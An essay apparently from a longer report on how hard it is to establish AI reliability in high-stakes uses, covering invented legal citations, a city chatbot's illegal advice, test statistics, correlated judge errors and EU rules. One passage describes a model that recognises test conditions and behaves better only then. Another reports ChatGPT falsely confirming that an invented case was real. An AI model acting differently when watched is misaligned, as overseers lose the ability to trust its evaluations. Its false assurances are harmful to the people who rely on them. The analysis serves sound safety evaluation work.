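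The tools have changed since 2024, so these rates are out of date. But the second kind of error, misdescribing a real case, is likely to remain a problem for any tool of this type, because searching a database makes it easier to cite real cases but doesn't guarantee that they are described correctly. A lawyer can spot an invented case in a minute by searching for its name, but she has to read a real one to find out whether the tool has reversed its holding.

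### Counting court cases with invented citations

Some invented cases reach the courts. In 2023, in a passenger's lawsuit against the airline Avianca, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited several decisions invented by ChatGPT. The decisions had plausible names, docket numbers and quotations. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

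The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025, which shows that the problem is common and continued after the Avianca case.

Like the announcements of solved mathematics problems, the count can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people prepare with AI. The count also leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that a lawyer removed before filing.

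For the same reason, a rising count doesn't show that the models are getting worse. If the number of filings prepared with AI grows tenfold while the share with an invented citation halves, the number of cases will grow fivefold. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for such citations, which would raise the count even if nothing else changed.

### New York City's chatbot for businesses

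In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners follow the city's rules. The following March, the news site The Markup reported that its advice allowed practices that are illegal in the city, including employers taking a share of their workers' tips, landlords turning away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and shops refusing cash.

As with the invented citations, these examples don't give an error rate, because journalists were looking for mistakes. The chatbot is also old, and a current model with access to the city's laws might answer the same questions correctly. But the failure differs from those in the Oxford study, because the questions were short and complete, and a user who understood the answer and acted on it would have broken the law.

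The people most likely to use a city's chatbot are also the least able to spot its mistakes. A shop owner who asks whether she may refuse cash doesn't know the rule, and the answer looks like official advice because it is on the city's website. The city can warn users to check the answer, but to do that they have to find and read the rule that the chatbot was supposed to explain. A wrong answer may also harm someone who never used the chatbot, such as a waiter who loses his tips because his employer followed it.

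### Overreliance and the cost of checking

Overreliance is accepting a model's output more often than its accuracy justifies, as the Avianca lawyers did. The clinical officers in Kenya mostly made the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. Both groups failed to tell good output from bad. Telling people to trust the model less would have helped the lawyers but probably made the clinical officers' decisions worse.

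People can learn to tell good output from bad by checking it, but this takes time. Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand. Getting an answer from a model takes m minutes, checking it takes c minutes, and a share e of the answers are wrong and have to be redone by hand. The average time with full checking is

m + c + e × T

A lawyer might need 60 minutes to research a question herself. If a model takes 5 minutes to answer, checking takes 40, and one answer in five is wrong, she spends an average of 5 + 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 57 minutes, because she still has to do the research when the answer is wrong. That saves her three minutes. If she skips the checking, she saves 55 minutes but relies on a wrong answer one time in five. A busy person therefore has a strong reason not to check.

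Experience with a model can make people less likely to check its answers. At an error rate of 17%, a lawyer has a 39% chance of getting five correct answers in a row, after which checking may seem like a waste of time. At an error rate of 2%, she has a 36% chance of getting 50 in a row. A more accurate model makes fewer errors, but each check is also less likely to find one, which is one reason human review is a limited safeguard.

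Using a model saves much more time when its answers are quick to check. A program can test code in seconds, and a shop owner can quickly confirm a rule if the chatbot links to the exact paragraph. If the lawyer's check took 5 minutes instead of 40, she could check every answer and her average time would fall to 22 minutes.

With Penda's tool, the clinical officer makes a decision first and the model then checks it, which reverses the usual order. If the model misses a problem, the patient is usually no worse off than without the tool. The drawback is that the clinical officer still has to do the work herself. In the first study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, but in the later trial it took 11 minutes in both groups.

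## Why is reliability in high-stakes use so hard to establish?

If checking every answer takes too long, an organisation could instead test a model until confident that most answers don't need checking. Suppose a hospital wants a model that gives a dangerous answer less than once in 10,000 questions, so it asks the model 1,000 questions and finds no dangerous answers. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 questions on average would still pass this test 37% of the time, so passing is poor evidence that the model meets the target.

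### How many clean trials are enough?

If a model fails each question with probability p, and the questions are independent, its chance of answering n questions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any failure rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the solution to

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

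p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug regulators require companies to use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. After 1,000 clean answers, the hospital can rule out only failure rates above 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times its target. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean answers. If one of those answers is wrong, it needs about 47,000 answers in total.

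A model also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A model with a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of answering 30,000 questions without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to fail only about once in 285,000 questions.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a widely used service. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures in use by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. At a million queries a day, that rate would produce about 100 failures a day.

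### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers met the same problem decades ago with aircraft software, where a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

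By the rule of three, showing that software meets this requirement takes about 3 billion hours of running without a failure, or 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what someone with no prior opinion about a program should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

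So 1,000 perfect hours give only an even chance of another 1,000.

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to see one failure in a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected time is over a million years with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

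Fixing faults during testing improves reliability less and less as testing goes on, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Language models are easier to test in one way, because a developer can put 30,000 questions to one in an afternoon. Butler and Finelli show that testing takes far less time if a system receives few inputs in use and testers can run them quickly. But they also note that deciding whether each output is right can take much longer than running the program. If a doctor needs ten minutes to check each answer, checking 30,000 takes 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work.

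### Searching for failures

Ruling out common failures takes far fewer tests than ruling out rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to tests of whether models produce harmful answers. About 300 clean answers are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%. But suppose a tester thinks two failure rates are equally likely, one in 1,000 prompts and one in 2,000. After 520 clean answers, the size of one well-known test, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%.

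Testers can get more evidence from each attempt by looking for failures instead of waiting for them. Suppose a skilled team can get a harmful answer out of an unsafe model 90% of the time, but out of a safe one only 10%. If the team tries once and gets no harmful answer, the odds that the model is safe increase by a factor of nine. In the example with 520 answers, an ordinary test would need about 4,400 clean answers to shift the odds this much.

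Kaur, who works at the research lab of a security company, presents the 90% and 10% success rates as illustrations, not measurements. A real team would have to establish its rates by attacking models already known to be safe or unsafe, and for rare disasters there may be no such models. The gap between the two rates also matters, because a team that succeeds against 90% of both unsafe and safe models learns nothing from a failed attempt.

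### What the arithmetic assumes

All these numbers hold only if the test cases resemble the cases the model will handle in use. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift. Malaria, for example, is common in Kenya near Lake Victoria and rare in Nairobi, and it rises and falls with the rains. A model that is too quick to suggest malaria could do well at a lakeside clinic in the wet season but badly in Nairobi, or at the same clinic in the dry season. Thirty thousand error-free answers from the lakeside clinic would not rule this out. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem with ordinary software, whose reliability can vary greatly from one site to another.

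A model may also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested. A test of a customer-service agent might use a customer called "Test User" whose bookings all have round prices, unlike a real customer's. If the model recognises this and follows the rules more carefully, its test results are weak evidence of how it treats real customers. More tests of the same kind don't help. Kaur points out that if a single decision to behave well during tests determines all the results, thousands of results contain no more information than that decision.

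Another assumption is that the trials are independent. Suppose a tester asks 100 questions 300 times each and finds no failures in 30,000 answers. If the model tends to get the same questions wrong every time, as GPT-5 mini did with research hypotheses, the repeats add little. The evidence is closer to 100 trials, which can rule out only failure rates above 3%. Rewording each question 300 ways would help more, but it still wouldn't test the model on a disease that none of the questions mention.

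*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of clustering in 34 models' errors on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. When the models were given no extra information, between a third and three-fifths of all the potentially harmful errors came from 15 questions. A different set of 200 questions with none of these 15 would have made the models look much safer.

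The arithmetic also assumes that the system stays the same. But a hospital might test a model in March, and the company that runs it might replace it in June, perhaps under the same name. A new system prompt or search tool can change the answers too. Strictly speaking, the count of clean trials then goes back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about repairs, because a fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. They mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a fault in a recent software update caused a large outage in January 1990.

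Finally, the tester has to know the right answers. If 1% of an answer key is wrong, a perfect model will appear to fail 300 times in 30,000 questions, so the test can't confirm a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Real keys can be much worse, as with the faulty airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues discarded. Missing real failures is more dangerous. If a checker notices only half of them, a test of n questions with no observed failures supports an upper bound of 6/n on the failure rate instead of 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises readers of drug trials that report no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

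### Counting harm separately from failures

A failure rate counts a misspelled name and a fatal dose equally. Suppose a minor failure costs $50 to fix and a severe one causes $100,000 of harm. Two systems that each handle 10,000 requests could then have the same failure rate but cause very different amounts of harm.

| System | Minor failures | Severe failures | Accuracy | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
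| A | 200 | 0 | 98.0% | $10,000 |
| B | 18 | 2 | 99.8% | $200,900 |

System B fails a tenth as often as System A but does 20 times as much harm. A test of 1,000 requests would probably make B look better, because it would find about 20 failures by A and two by B. The test would also have an 82% chance of finding none of B's severe failures.

The table's figures also depend on knowing that A has no severe failures. If a test of 1,000 requests finds none, the rate could still be as high as 30 in 10,000 by the rule of three, and those 30 failures would cost $3 million. So the expected harm of either system depends mostly on failures that the test is unlikely to find.

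Rabanser and colleagues use the same formula, multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity. But they leave the result out of their overall reliability score, because a good average could hide a rare catastrophe. This concern seems right, and it applies to expected harm as well. A hospital may reasonably refuse a small chance of a death even if accepting it would mean less expected harm overall.

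Wind and colleagues show that accuracy and harm can change in different directions. A radiologist marked which wrong answer options could plausibly lead to serious harm if a doctor acted on them. The researchers gave the models passages from an online radiology reference, found by either a single search or a multi-step search. They measured a model's confidence by how often its repeated answers agreed.

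| | Single search | Search in several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.0% | 78.1% |
| High-risk errors | 9.6% | 10.3% |
| High-risk errors made with high confidence | 5.7% | 8.0% |

The rise in high-risk errors is small enough to be chance, but the rise in confident errors is harder to attribute to chance. A hospital that compared only accuracy would have chosen the elaborate search.

### Deferring to a person when confidence is low

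A system can pass a case to a person when its confidence is low, but this works only if the dangerous errors are among the low-confidence answers. In the radiology study, the models' confidence without search averaged 95% on correct answers and 88% on high-risk errors. High-risk errors made up 12.0% of answers, and the models made two-thirds of them with at least 80% confidence, so deferring every answer below 80% would have missed most of them.

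Giving the models better information helped more. High-risk errors fell to 2.6% when the researchers added a short explanation by a clinician. The clinician wrote it knowing the correct answer, so this is a best case that no clinic could reproduce. The error rate was still 260 times the hospital's target of 1 in 10,000, although these questions were probably harder than most.

### Conformal prediction

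Conformal prediction is a more formal way to handle uncertainty. The system gives a set of answers instead of just one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right answer. For example, a hospital could use 99 past cases with known diagnoses to produce sets meant to contain the correct diagnosis 90% of the time.

1. For each past case, it calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model found the truth surprising.
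2. It sorts the 99 scores and finds the 90th smallest, say 0.85.
3. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

The new patient's true diagnosis also has a score. If the new case is like the old ones, this score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In general,

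P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate the user has chosen. The model doesn't have to be calibrated, or even good. A bad model just produces long lists.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every order of the old and new cases is equally likely. Cases drawn at random from the same patient population meet this condition. If the 99 cases come from the dry season and the new patient arrives in the rainy season, the condition may not be met, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

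The guarantee is also only an average over all patients. If 5% of patients have an unusual condition and their sets never contain the right diagnosis, the system can still reach 90% overall by including the right diagnosis for about 95% of the others. Guaranteeing a very low error rate also takes a lot of data. The hospital would need at least 9,999 past cases to promise 99.99% without listing every possible diagnosis. For free text, someone would first have to define the set of possible answers.

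### A second model as checker

If two systems each fail once in 100 cases and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same case only once in 10,000. This would solve much of the problem, but it is hard to justify assuming that the failures are independent.

Software engineers have tried to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, imagine three versions that each fail once in a million runs and run once a second. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two versions fail together during an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to roughly 1 in 100. Proving that the versions almost never fail together would take as much testing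 as proving that a single program almost never fails.

In experiments, voting helped, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being harder than others. When one version fails, the input is probably a difficult one, so the others are more likely to fail too, even if the teams that wrote them never spoke.

Language models have more in common than those programs did, because they learn from much of the same text. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten models used as judges of other models' answers and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. This sounds low, but it matters a great deal when errors are rare. If two checkers are each wrong with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability

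p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.21, this is about 0.0022, or once in 460 cases instead of once in 10,000.

Choosing more accurate or more varied checkers doesn't reliably fix this. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models and models from the same developer shared more errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

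Wind and colleagues tested a vote among three models from different companies, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1, on radiology questions. The vote was wrong on 14.5% of the questions, and in about half of those cases all three models had chosen the same wrong option. When all three read the same search results, the vote was wrong on 13.0% of questions, but more than two-thirds of those errors were unanimous, so a doctor who trusted unanimous answers would have accepted most of the errors.

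A second model is still worth having if it catches errors the first one makes. Hossain and colleagues suggest measuring whether it does on a small set of cases with trusted answers, which seems better than assuming the two models' errors are independent.

### Human reviewers

A reviewer who catches nine out of ten errors reduces the failure rate by a factor of ten. But if a model makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 answers and the reviewer reads 500 a day, she will see one about once a month. Staying alert for something so rare is hard. The clinical officers in Kenya often ignored good advice even though they had frequent warnings.

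An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in the work they check, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. This could also greatly reduce the number of checks needed. Suppose 300 trials support a model error rate below 1%, and reviewers catch all 300 planted errors, which supports a miss rate below 1%. Together, these results suggest that fewer than about 1 in 10,000 answers will be wrong and get past the reviewer, with about 600 checks instead of 30,000.

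The calculation is valid only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the model's real ones. A reviewer might catch every obviously wrong dose but miss a fluent misreading of a court's decision. Some cases are also hard for both people and models, so reviewers may miss more errors on the questions the model tends to get wrong.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), sent to the US standards agency, suggests that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. But if its work is slow to check, like the lawyer's research, the agent may end up working alone in practice.

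### Proofs

Testing can only sample a program's behaviour, while a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no real problem for which proofs gave practically complete assurance. Engineers have since proved entire small programs correct, including seL4, the core of an operating system.

Proving that a program works requires an exact specification of what it should do, and for many high-stakes tasks, such as diagnosing a patient, nobody can write one. Some narrower rules can be specified exactly, such as "never give a child more than 60 mg per kilogram a day." A hospital can put a small program between the model and the pharmacy to block any dose above that limit, and can prove that the program works, but the model can still recommend the wrong drug at a permitted dose.

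The proof also applies to a description of the world, which may be wrong. If a nurse enters the child's weight in pounds instead of kilograms, the program will enforce the wrong limit while still meeting its specification.

### Staged release

A developer can release a system to a few users first and expand only if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from an early failure and tests the system on real cases, which removes much of the worry about distribution shift. If the first 3,000 uses produce no serious failure, the rule of three supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, which may be enough to justify the next 30,000 uses.

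Early users bear the risk of failures that laboratory tests missed. Monitoring can find only the failures that someone notices and reports. A wrong train time is obvious within the hour, but a missed cancer may not be discovered for years, by which time the developer has probably replaced the model several times. The Princeton comment recommends structured incident reporting, as in aviation, where staff can report mistakes anonymously. Such reports help identify new kinds of failure but, like the count of court cases with invented citations, they can't show how often failures occur.

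### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place, with evidence for each step. For a model that suggests doses, the argument might be that tests show it is rarely wrong, that a proven program blocks every overdose, and that pharmacists catch most of the remaining errors. Laying out the argument this way lets critics see which claim it depends on most and challenge that claim. For example, they might ask whether the pharmacists will be as careful once they know about the program.

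Combining evidence doesn't remove the problem of rare failures, though. Littlewood and Strigini found that a good development record followed by a long clean test justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. If a developer's last eight systems were all safe enough, and nothing else is known, their formula gives a 90% chance that the next one will be too:

(n + 1) / (n + 2) = 9/10

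This also assumes that the new system is like the old ones, which is doubtful for a model with new abilities.

The argument itself may also be wrong. If there is a 1% chance that a safety case leaves out something fatal, it can't support a claim that the chance of disaster is one in a million, however good the evidence for each step. People who want approval for a system usually write its safety case, so independent review is important.

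### Are people held to the same standard?

It may seem unfair to demand proof of near-perfection from language models when the alternative is a tired person or no one at all. Doctors are not tested on 30,000 cases before they see patients, and aircraft software has not always met this standard either. *Design for Validation* quotes an official at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitting that the agency could not fully verify the Airbus A320's software, which it had certified anyway.

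This objection is often right. Littlewood and Strigini accept a version of it for robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk because human surgeons fail fairly often. In the first Kenyan study, doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI. If a tool reduces those errors, it would make little sense to refuse it there because nobody has shown that it fails less than once in 10,000 visits.

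Comparing a model with people is also much easier than proving that failures are extremely rare. If clinicians make a serious error in 5% of cases without a model and 3% with one, a trial with about 1,500 cases in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison should use the same kinds of cases in both groups, count harm as well as errors, and measure what people do with the model.

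An equal error rate doesn't always mean equal risk. Suppose each of 1,000 clinics independently has a 1% chance of adopting a dangerous dosing rule in a given year. On average ten clinics will adopt one, and it is practically impossible that all of them will. If every clinic instead relies on one model with the same 1% chance, then in 99 years out of 100 no clinic adopts the rule, and in the other year all 1,000 do. The average is still ten clinics a year, but a health service that can cope with ten bad clinics may be unable to cope with 1,000.

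Shared errors also remove some of the usual ways to escape or notice a mistake. A patient can get a second opinion, and a job applicant whom one manager wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere. These options help much less if the second doctor and the other employers use the same model, or different models that make the same mistakes. A pharmacist may notice that one doctor prescribes differently from the others, but not if every doctor has changed at once.

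The developer of a widely used model can correct a known error everywhere in a day, whereas retraining thousands of doctors takes years. Even so, comparing the model with people is not enough when many people depend on it and a shared failure would do more harm than the same number of separate ones. The comparison is fair when failures are scattered, someone will notice them and the damage is limited.

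### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act regulates the accuracy of "high-risk" systems but does not set a maximum failure rate. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their interaction with people. Providers must state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system.

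The high-risk category includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who receives public benefits, as well as many medical devices. It also includes tools that help judges research the law, but generally not similar tools for lawyers.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

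Article 15 doesn't specify how many trials a provider must run or how to weigh severe failures against minor ones. Under the Act, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Until some are accepted, a hospital that reads "99.9% accurate" in the instructions will have to ask the provider which cases it tested and what happened in the other 0.1%.
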